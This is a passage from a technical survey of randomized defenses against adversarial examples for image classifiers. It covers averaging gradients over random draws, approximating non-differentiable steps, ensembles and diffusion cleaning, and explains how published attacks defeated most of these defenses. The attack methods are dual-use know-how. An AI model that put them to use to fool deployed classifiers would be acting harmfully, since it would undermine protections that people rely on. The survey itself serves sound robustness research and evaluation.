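Suppose a defense picks one of two transformations with equal probability. The attacker can set two numbers, a and b, each between −1 and 1. The classifier's margin is positive when its answer is right and negative when it is wrong. Under the two transformations, the margins are

m₁ = 0.5 − 2a + b and m₂ = 0.5 + a − 2b.

| The attacker's target | a | b | m₁ | m₂ | Average |
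|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First transformation alone | 1 | −1 | −2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Second transformation alone | −1 | 1 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of the two | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The attack on the first transformation moves b in the wrong direction for the second, so under the second transformation the classifier is more confident of the right answer than it was before the attack. A researcher who tested only such attacks would conclude that randomization works. But an attacker can instead minimize the average margin, 0.5 − 0.5a − 0.5b, which is lowest at a = b = 1. This single change fools the classifier under either transformation.

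Attackers under a per-pixel limit usually use only the sign of each entry in the gradient and move every pixel by the same amount. They have to average the gradients across draws before taking the signs. In the same example, a step against m₁ raises a and lowers b, and an equal step against m₂ does the reverse, so an attacker who uses one draw per step drifts around the starting point. If the attacker averages the gradients first, every step raises both a and b. Averaging the two attacks after completing them separately doesn't help, because the average of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) is (0, 0), which leaves the input unchanged.

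This last mistake appears in at least one published evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 defenses, including mixup inference, which blends the input image with randomly chosen other images and averages the network's outputs over the blends. Its designers had tested it with an attack that averaged several finished adversarial examples, and they reported about 57 percent accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues computed gradients through the whole blending step, which averages over the blends automatically. Accuracy fell to 43.9 percent, close to the 42.5 percent the same network reached without the defense.

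There may be no change that works on average. If the margins were 0.5 − 2a and 0.5 + 2a, any change that hurt the classifier under one transformation would help it under the other, so no choice of a would fool it under both. A defender would want transformations that conflict in this way, but the classifier must still label an honest user's photo correctly under all of them. A slightly enlarged photo still contains nearly all the patterns the classifier relies on. A change that imitates such a pattern is therefore likely to keep working under many small shifts, especially if the attacker optimizes it to do so.

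### Transformations without a usable gradient

Some defenses include a step that has no useful gradient, the simplest being rounding. If a defense reduces each pixel to eight brightness levels, a tiny change usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the computed gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the pixel. Guo and colleagues argued that a good transformation should be both random and hard to differentiate, and they considered the difficulty of differentiating quilting and total variance minimization a strength of both methods.

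Athalye, Carlini and Wagner get around such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the real defense to get the classifier's output, but calculates the gradient with the step replaced by a similar function that has one. Most of these transformations return an image that looks much like the original, so the replacement can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, and the attack may need more iterations, but over many of them the direction is usually good enough. If the step is also random, the attacker averages the gradient over several draws.

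### What happened to the 2017 and 2018 defenses

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner let the attacker know the network and the defense, including the distribution of its random choices. The attacker didn't know the actual choices, because the defense made them only when the finished image arrived.

For resizing and padding, they optimized each image over the whole distribution of patterns. Images could differ from the originals by up to 0.031 of the brightness range, or about 8 levels, compared with 10 in Xie's single-step test. They tried to make the classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label and counted an attack as a success only if it worked in all ten random draws. The lowest accuracy that Xie and colleagues had found for Inception-v3 was 32.8 percent. The new attack reduced accuracy to 0 and produced the chosen label every time. They attribute the earlier result to overfitting, meaning that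 images optimized on 21 fixed patterns had become too specific to those patterns.

Requiring an image to fool the classifier in ten out of ten random draws is a strict test, since an image that fooled it in 90 percent of draws would pass only about 35 percent of the time. The test also measures reuse directly, because customers with the same model and the same random defense differ only in their draws. Sending one image to ten customers is therefore equivalent to sending it to one customer ten times.

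The transformations of Guo and colleagues had also done well in the team's own tests, where the attacker knew at most the network's weights and never the transformation. Quilting stopped 80 to 90 percent of attacks when the researchers retrained the network on quilted images and the attacker worked on an ordinary network. When the attacker worked on the retrained network itself, the random transformations still left up to half of the images correctly classified. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later used EOT against cropping, BPDA against JPEG compression and reduced brightness levels, and both together against quilting and total variance minimization. Their attacks cut the accuracy of even the strongest defense from more than 60 percent to 0, using the smallest size of change that Guo and colleagues had considered. Guo's team told Athalye's team that quilting might hold up better if the attacker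 lacked full details of the process, but those details would then be a secret key, and the model would be protected by secrecy rather than randomness.

The 2018 attack on stochastic activation pruning averaged ten gradients per step and appeared to reduce accuracy to 0 percent at the 0.031 limit. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) corrected this result in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*. When Carlini reprogrammed the defense, he left out its averaging of the network's output over many random passes. To restore accuracy on ordinary images, he doubled the number of draws per layer, which weakens the defense because fewer activations become zero. In a large layer with equal activations, doubling the draws would raise the share that survives from about 63 to 86 percent.

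Against the correct version, with outputs averaged over 100 passes, the attack produced the chosen wrong label for fewer than half of the images, even after more than 10,000 steps. Dhillon and Carlini then made images on the same network without pruning, and the pruned network gave these the chosen label 70 percent of the time. Pruning had made the attacker's search harder but had changed the network's behavior only a little. So they ran each image through the pruned network but took the gradients from the unpruned one, which is a form of BPDA. This reduced accuracy to 0.1 percent.

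The defense therefore failed after all, although averaging ten gradients didn't defeat it. One wrong setting had made a failed attack look successful, which is a reason for caution about the other figures. The two teams found the error only because both had published their code.

### ME-Net and the missing average

By 2019, researchers who proposed a defense usually knew about EOT and BPDA, but some still didn't account for all of the randomness. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) designed *ME-Net*, which drops random pixels and then reconstructs the image. The reconstruction relies on natural images being so regular that a few broad patterns of rows and columns account for most of their content. An adversarial change is usually finer and less regular, so the researchers hoped that dropping pixels would break it up and that the reconstruction would bring back only the picture. They trained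 the network on ten randomly masked and reconstructed versions of each image, and the finished defense uses one new mask per query.

ME-Net was very effective against images prepared in advance. Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the target network on CIFAR-10, attacked the copy, and tested the resulting images on the defended model. Depending on the attack, the defended model classified 91.8 to 93.6 percent of the images correctly, compared with 7.6 to 24.8 percent for an undefended one. The researchers also ran white-box attacks with BPDA.

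Tramèr and colleagues noticed that these white-box attacks did not average over the masks. Yang's team had restarted the attack several times, but a restart doesn't help if each step still follows the gradient for one random mask. With the same kind of attack, Tramèr and colleagues measured an accuracy of 35 percent for a standard ME-Net model and 50 percent for an adversarially trained one, in line with the original paper. When they averaged the gradient over 40 masks per step, accuracy fell to 15 and 32 percent. Adversarial training alone gives the same architecture an accuracy of over 40 percent, so adding ME-Net made the model less robust, probably because the attack used in training was too weak to supply good adversarial examples.

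The remaining 15 percent probably doesn't come from the random masks. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the network without the masking and reconstruction, they could not push its accuracy below 10 percent. Training on masked images had apparently made the network rely somewhat less on fragile patterns. This helps, but every customer gets the same network, so it doesn't prevent attacks from being reused.

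### Images prepared without knowledge of the defense

Attackers can also apply random transformations while they prepare an image. Randomization may therefore fail to stop even the many attackers who won't know which defense a product uses, although the early results suggest it might. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) describes an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing gradients, using the same steps as Xie's defense. An image that keeps working through these changes depends less on the details of one model. The researchers also tried rotation, flipping and other transformations, and resizing with padding produced the images that transferred best. When they transformed the image at every step, the images tended to fool the attacked model less often but more often fooled models the researchers could not see.

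*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) extended the idea by optimizing each image over a set of shifted copies. Combined with input diversity and using four ordinary models as surrogates, the attack fooled eight defenses 82 percent of the time on average. However, *The Scissors Effect* (2026) finds that adding random resizing to an attack can reduce transfer when the surrogate is a robust model.

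Prepared images succeed much less often when they are made on only one surrogate. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025), images made on Inception-v3 with input diversity fooled a defense based on random resizing and padding 8.0 percent of the time, and an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 network without random steps 9.4 percent of the time. Xie's contest entry placed its random steps in front of a network of this type. If the later study used that entry, most of the resistance came from adversarial training, and randomization lowered the attack's success rate by only 1.4 percentage points. Randomization helped much more in the 2017 contest, perhaps because of the attacks used then, many of which probably fitted their surrogates too closely.

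### What the attacker pays

EOT makes an attack slower, roughly in proportion to the number of draws per step. Some designers still rely on this. *MOAT* (2026), a defense against images that make vision models run slowly, resizes each input at random, and its designers argue that EOT would significantly increase the computation needed for an adaptive attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reject such arguments, holding that a defense does not become more robust when an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Whether extra computation can ever count as security depends partly on how often the attacker must repeat it, and here the attacker does it only once for all customers.

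Other researchers now treat EOT as a routine check. For example, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tests a new randomized classifier with attacks that average five draws per step. It also reports several other diagnostics, because an attack that handles randomness badly makes a defense look stronger than it is. The corrected result on activation pruning supports this caution, because an attack that averaged ten draws still failed there but a different attack succeeded.

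Randomization can also force the attacker to make larger changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues found that an image generally needs a larger change to survive a wider range of transformations. For instance, an image needed a smaller change to survive rotations of up to 30 degrees than to survive rotation, shifting and rescaling together. If the required change exceeds the permitted limit, averaging no longer helps the attacker. Resizing a photo by at most 31 pixels kept the required change far below that limit. Defenders could still use many more transformations, or much stronger ones, but they would have to accept some loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

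## Can more or better randomness rescue the defense?

Most of the random transformations that researchers broke in 2018 changed each photo only a little, so one well-chosen adversarial change could survive nearly all of them. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) transformed photos much more heavily. They combined many transformations that attackers could each defeat on its own, hoping that no single adversarial change would survive all the combinations.

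### Up to ten transformations per photo

The defense, BaRT, has a pool of 25 transformations, such as swirling the photo, adding noise, zooming, shifting the colors and JPEG compression. For each photo, it chooses up to ten, gives each one random settings and applies them in random order. Ten transformations can be applied in about 3.6 million different orders, not counting the settings.

*Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, the team's own account from NVIDIA, gives these results for ImageNet. "Top-1" means the network's first guess is right, and "top-5" means the right label is among its five best guesses.

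| Network | Top-1, no attack | Top-5, no attack | Top-1, attacked | Top-5, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76% | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| Inception v3 with adversarial training | 78% | 94% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| ResNet50 with BaRT, 5 transformations | 65% | 85% | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet50 with BaRT, 10 transformations | 65% | 85% | 36% | 57% |

Raff and colleagues claimed an improvement of up to 24 times over earlier work, comparing the 36 percent in the last row with the 1.5 percent of an adversarially trained network of a different design. The defense lowered top-1 accuracy on ordinary photos by 11 points. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, ten transformations cut the success rate to zero.

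The attacks averaged gradients over 40 random draws per step, and all the experiments together took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's DGX servers. The team compared this to cryptography, where an attack may be possible in principle but require too much computation to try. However, a single attack took only part of that time.

### What the tests of BaRT missed

Some of BaRT's transformations have no usable gradient, so Raff's team trained small neural networks to imitate them and took gradients through the imitations, a form of BPDA. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) examined whether this worked, in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. Raff's team helped with details but could not release their code or model, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defense. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and let the attack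 change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels.

| How the attacker computed gradients | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Imitation networks for most transformations | 52.3% |
| Pretending that every transformation leaves the image unchanged | 36.5% |
| True gradients where they exist, imitation networks elsewhere | 25.2% |

Attacks that used the imitation networks did worse than attacks that ignored the transformations. Each output pixel of an imitation network could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, but cropping a 224-pixel photo can move pixels much farther. The networks were also trained on unaltered photos, but during an attack they received photos that other transformations had already altered.

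BaRT might still have failed because of poorly chosen settings, so Sitawarin and colleagues tried to build the best defense of this kind. They used 33 differentiable transformations and tuned the settings for robustness with an automated search. A standard EOT attack reduced accuracy only from 89.0 to 70.8 percent, but their own attack reduced it to 6.3 percent. They made each adversarial image once and tested it ten times with new random draws, so this result applies directly to reuse.

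Heavy randomization makes the gradient differ greatly from draw to draw, and the new attack copes better with this noise. If the noise has size σ, theory for simple problems puts the attacker's remaining error after T steps at roughly 1/T + σ/√T. Halving σ therefore saves about three quarters of the steps once the second term dominates. The attack reduces the noise or its effects in three ways:

- It averages the network's raw scores over the draws before computing the loss. Standard EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. The new loss is simply the gap between the best wrong class and the right one.
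- It gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, a technique from research on transfer.
- It keeps several running averages of past gradients, so that one misleading step does little damage.

All three matter. With the running averages alone, accuracy fell only to 23 percent, and with the other two changes alone, to 51 percent.

BaRT's designers noticed that successive steps of their attack pointed in almost perpendicular directions, and they took this as evidence that no single change could work against so many combinations. The later result suggests that such changes did exist, but that the gradient estimates were too noisy for the attack to find them.

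Adversarial training without any randomness did much better than the tuned defense, with 37.1 percent compared with 6.3 percent on Imagenette and 45.3 percent compared with 29.9 percent on CIFAR-10. Combining the two gave 8.7 percent on Imagenette and 41.3 percent on CIFAR-10. The combination may have suffered from weak training examples, because the researchers could run only 50 attack steps per example and the attack needs more than 1,000 to reach full strength.

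The outlook is less clear for BaRT with its original transformations, including those without gradients. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked that version on CIFAR-10 by combining EOT with a running average of past gradients. The defended network's accuracy under this attack rose with the number of transformations, from 3.4 percent with one to 15 percent with five and 43.5 percent with ten. But Sitawarin's tuned defense also kept 70.8 percent accuracy until it faced a better attack, so 43.5 percent is best read as an upper limit on BaRT's robustness.

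### Many defenses were barely random

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested whether attackers had needed EOT against the earlier defenses. They reran published attacks on five defenses with a single random draw per step, adjusting only the number and size of the steps. The attacks still succeeded 96.1 to 100 percent of the time. Against Xie's random resizing, their attack matched the original's results with 200 gradient computations instead of 30,000.

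An attack that takes many small steps gets a new random draw at each one, so the steps together average over the draws even if no single step does. This works when gradients from different draws mostly agree, but less well when they conflict, as in ME-Net.

Gao and colleagues reused the official code of the earlier attacks, so their 100 percent result for stochastic activation pruning may reflect the programming error that Dhillon and Carlini had corrected in 2020. A simpler test supports the general point. They rotated each photo by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction and allowed the attacker 50 gradient computations. The attack fooled the classifier every time and produced a chosen wrong label 99 percent of the time, whether it used ten steps with five draws each or 50 steps with one draw each.

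Averaging began to help the attacker when the noise was heavy. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of half the full brightness range. With 1,000 gradient computations, an attack that took 100 steps and averaged ten draws at each step produced the chosen label in 40.3 percent of cases, compared with 34.8 percent for an attack that took 1,000 steps with one draw each. Noise this strong does hinder attackers, but a classifier needs special training to recognize anything through it.

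### How accuracy removes the protection

Designers usually train the network on transformed photos so that honest users still get the right answer. Gao and colleagues argue that this training defeats the purpose of the defense. Let F be the classifier and t a random transformation. F is invariant to the transformations if

F(t(x)) = F(x) for every input x and every t.

Suppose an attacker finds an image that fools F with no defense in place. If F is invariant, it gives the same wrong answer after any transformation, so the attacker can ignore the defense.

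Real classifiers are only partly invariant, and Gao and colleagues study this case with a small model. Each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve centered at +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The best classifier uses only the sign. The attacker can shift the number by up to ε, and the defense adds random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ. For ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give the following values.

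| Classifier | Right without attack | Share of these still right under attack | Right under attack, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise added, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise added, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Adjusted classifier, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as in the third column, which leaves out inputs that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. By that measure, the noise helps at first, but the benefit shrinks as the classifier adjusts and disappears once voting has restored full accuracy. The last column counts all inputs, and there the noisy classifier gets fewer right under attack than the undefended one. The apparent gain therefore comes entirely from excluding the errors that the noise itself causes.

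They prove that, in this setting, the robustness the defense provides strictly decreases as invariance rises. The proof assumes two classes with bell-shaped distributions, a classifier that adapts by moving its boundary and taking a majority vote, and an attacker who knows how the defense draws its noise. It doesn't cover photos, so they also ran experiments on Imagenette. With up to six BaRT transformations, training on transformed photos raised accuracy above 90 percent and the attack's success rate to nearly 100 percent. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 or more, the attack could almost never force a chosen label at first, but this became much easier after the model was trained on noisy photos.

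The argument requires the classifier to be invariant on both ordinary and adversarial images, but designers only want invariance on ordinary ones. A network that gave consistent predictions on ordinary images but erratic ones on adversarial images would avoid the trade-off, and Gao and colleagues name this as a goal for future work. They also suggest splitting a task into independent parts, such as the frequency bands of a spoken word, and choosing among them at random, so that an attacker would have to fool all of them.

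### Trying the same image again

Fresh randomness also has a cost that a single test cannot reveal. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who keeps resubmitting one image until the classifier makes a mistake. If the classifier gets the image right with probability p on each independent try, it gets it right N times in a row with probability

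p × p × … × p = p^N.

If a randomized classifier has a 90 percent chance of resisting an adversarial input on each independent try, its chance of resisting every try is 59 percent after five tries, 35 percent after ten and 12 percent after 20. A classifier that always uses the same noise gives the same answer each time, so the attacker gains nothing by trying the same input again.

This applies to each image separately, and an average can hide it. A robust accuracy of 90 percent could mean that every image has p = 0.9, or that the classifier always gets 90 percent of images right and the rest wrong, in which case repeated tries don't help the attacker. Real classifiers fall between the two. Lucas and colleagues tested randomized smoothing, which classifies several noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. They used 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image. Against repeated tries,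 the version with fresh noise was less robust than the version with fixed noise at every setting, even with 100 copies per vote.

A fixed noise pattern unique to each customer is closer to a salt than fresh noise is, because resending the same input to a customer doesn't improve the attacker's chances. Suppose an attacker sends one prepared image to 20 customers, and each customer's noise gives it a 10 percent chance of success. With one try per customer, the attacker can expect two successes with either kind of noise. With 20 tries per customer, the expected number rises to between 17 and 18 under fresh noise but stays at two under fixed noise. The calculation assumes that the attacker can easily make repeated tries and that failures don't alert anyone.

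### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

The best-known randomized defense since BaRT is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022. It uses a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise a little at a time. DiffPure mixes the incoming image x₀ with Gaussian noise z, using a number a between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the image remains:

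x = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · z.

The noise should drown out the adversarial change while leaving the main shapes visible. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, in most versions adding a little fresh noise each time, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Since the model rebuilds a natural-looking image, the classifier doesn't have to recognize noisy ones.

Lucas and colleagues attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of randomness. The original version kept 88 percent robust accuracy. Accuracy fell to 67 percent when every image got the same noise and to 83 percent when the defense alternated between two noise patterns, but with three patterns it matched the original. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from DiffPure's cleaning of the images, and they advise designers to avoid randomness where possible.

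These figures may count less against fixed noise when the goal is to prevent reuse. A customer with fixed noise is 21 points worse off against an attacker who works on that customer's own version, but a salt doesn't protect a single account from a dedicated attacker either. Lucas and colleagues did not measure how often an image made for one noise pattern works under another, which would be the useful test. The jump from 67 to 83 percent with just two patterns may mean that images fitted to one often fail under the other, but alternating patterns also disturb the attacker's search, which could explain part of the gain.

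Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the cleaning. They gave the attacker some or all of the random numbers that the defense would use. A version of the defense that draws noise only at the start lost almost all its robustness. A version that also draws noise during the cleaning kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the initial noise, but lost most of it when the attacker knew all the noise. They infer that the randomness hides the most effective direction of attack and that the cleaning itself can be weak.

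Two differences might explain the disagreement. Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component. If their fixed version still drew noise during the cleaning, their result would agree with that of Liu and colleagues, who also found that robustness persisted in that case. Lucas and colleagues also used a different attack, taken from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing defenses. Sitawarin and colleagues had found AutoAttack poorly suited to random defenses, since it left accuracy at 85.5 percent while their own attack reduced it to 6.3 percent.

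### Attacks on diffusion cleaning since 2023

Estimates of DiffPure's robustness have fallen as attacks have improved. Liu and colleagues measured 69.0 percent when the attack used one random draw per step and 56.0 percent when it used ten. Lee and Kim (2023) had already objected in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that researchers tested such defenses with attacks designed for adversarially trained models.

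One practical obstacle is that DiffPure runs the diffusion model dozens of times per image, so storing everything needed for an exact gradient can exceed a GPU's memory. *ADBM* (2024) describes an attack that gets the full gradient by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, and combines this with many steps and many random draws. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that treating the cleaning step as if it left the image unchanged works fairly well against blurring or JPEG compression, but much less well against diffusion models because they alter even clean images substantially. An evaluation that relies on this shortcut will therefore make diffusion cleaning look too strong.

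Adding more noise helps only up to a point. *DiffAttack* (2023) varied how far the defense pushes an image toward pure noise and found that a moderate amount gave the best robust accuracy. With little noise, the process is short and attackers can compute its gradients easily, while a lot of noise makes the diffusion model rebuild the image less faithfully, which lowers accuracy even without an attack.

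Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that averaging gradients over all random draws can mislead the attacker, and they concentrate their attack on the draws that are easiest to exploit. They also say that testing each image only once understates the risk from resubmission, the weakness that Lucas and colleagues described.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) bring these objections together in *DiffBreak*. They argue that a gradient attack on the whole system works mainly by steering the diffusion model into producing an image the classifier gets wrong. They attribute earlier favorable results to inaccurate gradients and tests with a single random cleaning per image. The published abstract says that the defense "collapses" once an evaluation accounts for its randomness and for resubmission.

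Another group's paper, *TARO* (2026), supports this. It applied an attack from *DiffBreak* to two standard forms of diffusion cleaning on CIFAR-10, and both fell to 0.0 percent. The attack spreads smooth changes over the image and limits a measure of how different the image looks to people, rather than how much each pixel changes, so the result is not directly comparable with the 56 percent above. Smooth changes resemble natural variation in photos, so the diffusion model is unlikely to remove them. *TARO* also reports that its own cleaning method holds up considerably better, but that claim still needs testing with the kind of independent attack that defeated earlier methods.

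### Why randomized smoothing comes with a guarantee

Randomized smoothing is the main exception to this record of broken defenses, because it has a mathematical guarantee. If the vote across noisy copies of the input is too close, the defense can return no answer.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of σ, and the classifier labels a share p of all possible noisy copies "dog". An attacker who moves the image by a distance d, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d as well. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many votes can change. In the worst case, the share for "dog" falls to

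p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. "Dog" keeps its majority as long as p′ is above one half, which means that

d < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, no change shorter than 0.64 can alter the result. A change of length 0.3 leaves "dog" with at least 75 percent of the votes. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 brightness values, a length of 0.64 is equivalent to changing every value by about 2.9 levels out of 255. The guarantee therefore covers much smaller changes than the limit of about 8 levels that tests often allow attackers.

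This derivation does not require the attacker to be ignorant. The share p is a fixed average that anyone with the model can estimate. With unlimited noisy copies, the defense would give the same answer every time. The protection comes from averaging over a neighborhood of the image.

In practice the defense has to estimate p from a limited sample of noisy copies, and this estimate requires fresh randomness. Lucas and colleagues explain that a defense loses its guarantee if it always reuses the same known noise, because the attacker can tailor an image to those copies, which then no longer represent the whole cloud. Yet their attacks did no better against fixed noise than against fresh noise once the defense used about five or more copies.

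Smoothing doesn't make customers' models differ. An adversarial image inside the guaranteed distance fails against all of them, apart from rare sampling errors. Outside that distance, an image that changes the average vote of one customer's model to the wrong answer does the same to every customer with the same model.

### Noise against attackers who search by queries

Randomness helps more against an attacker who has neither the model nor a good surrogate and must search by querying the target. *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao and colleagues' summary of their own work, says random defenses do make attacks harder in this setting. BaRT's designers had not tested this setting. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) chose BaRT for black-box tests partly because of an earlier claim that attacks without gradients most often fail because of randomization.

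Such an attacker changes the image slightly, compares the model's scores before and after, and keeps the change if it helps. A defender can make these scores vary randomly by adding noise to the image or to the activations inside the network. Suppose a useful change raises the score for the wrong label by 0.01, while the noise gives each score a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.028, nearly three times the effect the attacker is looking for.

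The attacker can counter the randomness by repeating each query and averaging the scores. If the variation follows a bell curve, averaging n scores divides its standard deviation by √n.

| Queries averaged at each point | Total queries per comparison | Chance of judging the change correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64% |
| 5 | 10 | 79% |
| 10 | 20 | 87% |
| 22 | 44 | 95% |

Without noise, each comparison would take two queries. In this example, the defense makes a reliable comparison take about 22 times as many, and a search may need thousands of comparisons. The attacker can use fewer queries by testing larger changes, which have clearer effects, or by accepting some wrong decisions and relying on later steps to correct them. The noise must also be small enough not to change the answers honest users receive.

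The need for extra queries protects a product more if its provider limits queries, charges for them or notices unusual patterns. Even then, the attacker has to search only once if the resulting image works on other customers. Gao and colleagues add that an attacker may infer the transformations from the outputs and then average over them on a private copy, unless the defense changes its set of transformations over time.

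## Does an ensemble of different models remove the shared weakness?

Defenses that use random noise or random transformations still rely on a single model, so every customer is exposed to that model's weaknesses. The ensembles discussed here instead run every input through several models and average their outputs or take a vote. Picking one model at random for each query is a different defense. Defenders hope that an input that fools one model in the ensemble will not fool the majority.

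### When a vote helps

Suppose an attacker prepares an image on some other model, and the image has a 20 percent chance of fooling each of three members. If the members fail independently, the chance that it fools at least two of them is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

If three models each fail on 20 percent of adversarial images, and their failures are independent, a majority vote cuts the attacker's success rate by about half. With five models, it falls to 5.8 percent. If all the models fail on the same images, the rate stays at 20 percent however many there are. Voting raises the attacker's success rate when independent models each fail more than half the time. For example, three models that each fail 70 percent of the time give the attacker a 78 percent chance of success.

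Ensemble members trained in the ordinary way are far from independent. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that a standard gradient attack on ensembles of normally trained models with the same architecture found images that fooled every member.

Independence also helps much less against an attacker who has a copy of the ensemble. Suppose each of three members misclassifies a given photo after 1 percent of the permitted changes, independently of the others. About 300 changes in a million then fool at least two members. A random change would almost never be one of these, but the attacker needs only one and can search for it in private.

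### Attacking every member at once

The search is simple because the attacker can add up the members' losses. If Lₖ is the loss of member k and δ is the change to the image x, the attacker maximizes

L₁(x + δ) + L₂(x + δ) + … + L_K(x + δ),

using the same calculation as in EOT but computing all K terms exactly instead of sampling them. An ensemble of five models makes each step about five times as expensive.

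Some ways of combining outputs make the attack easier still. Suppose two members score "dog" 2 points above "cat", and a third, under attack, scores "cat" 6 points above "dog". A vote gives "dog", but averaging the scores puts "cat" ahead by 0.67 points, so the attacker has changed the ensemble's answer by strongly fooling one member. Converting each member's scores to probabilities before averaging limits this effect. Here, "dog" would win with an average probability of 59 percent.

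He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defenses produces a strong one. They attacked three combinations, with full knowledge of each, and looked for the smallest change that worked, measured as straight-line distance with pixel values from 0 to 1.

The first combination, feature squeezing, compares a classifier's outputs on the original image, a version with fewer brightness levels and a blurred version. It flags the image if the outputs differ too much. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack fooled the classifier and escaped detection for every image. It changed the images by 4.76 on average, compared with 3.86 against brightness reduction alone and 1.38 without a defense.

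Another ensemble combined specialists, each trained to distinguish only some of the digits, with one classifier trained on all ten. Its designers assumed that an attacker could not fool all of them at once. He et al. summed the losses of every member that could recognize the chosen wrong digit and found images that all those members classified as that digit, with an average change of 2.50.

For the third combination, they ran three separately published detectors of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and rejected an image if any detector flagged it. The average change needed rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still too small to see. They also measured how often images made to evade one detector evaded the others.

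| Images made to evade | Also evaded Gong's detector | Also evaded Metzen's | Also evaded Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | – |

Feinman's detector added little, since images that evaded either of the other two nearly always evaded it too. Images made to evade Feinman's detector evaded the others only about a fifth of the time, but the combination still failed. Low transfer matters only if the attacker targets one member of the ensemble and relies on the same images evading the rest.

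### Four ways to train members that differ

The specialists differed because their designers had trained each one on different digits. Later designers trained all the members together on the same task and added a term to the training objective to reward differences between them. The kind of difference rewarded varies by design.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, proposed adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which works on the probabilities that members give to wrong labels. All members should call a dog a dog, but if one considers "cat" the next most likely label, another should prefer "truck". An attack then has more trouble pushing them all toward the same wrong answer. For each photo, ADP takes each member's probabilities, removes the correct label and scales the remaining list to length 1. These lists form the columns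 of a matrix M. Training adds up the members' ordinary losses and subtracts

α · H(F) + β · log det(MᵀM),

where F is the ensemble's average prediction, H is its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the labels, and α and β are weights. The determinant is the squared volume that the lists span. For two members it is 0 if their lists are identical and 1 if they have no wrong label in common. Pang and colleagues prove that the entropy term is necessary. Without it, training drives all the wrong-label probabilities to zero, and their proportions no longer matter.

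They trained three small ResNet-20 networks this way. The ensemble's error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 photos fell slightly, from 6.78 to 6.56 percent, although the individual networks got worse. In white-box tests with changes of up to 0.02 of the brightness range (5 levels), the ensemble's accuracy under a standard gradient attack rose from 6.6 to 30.4 percent.

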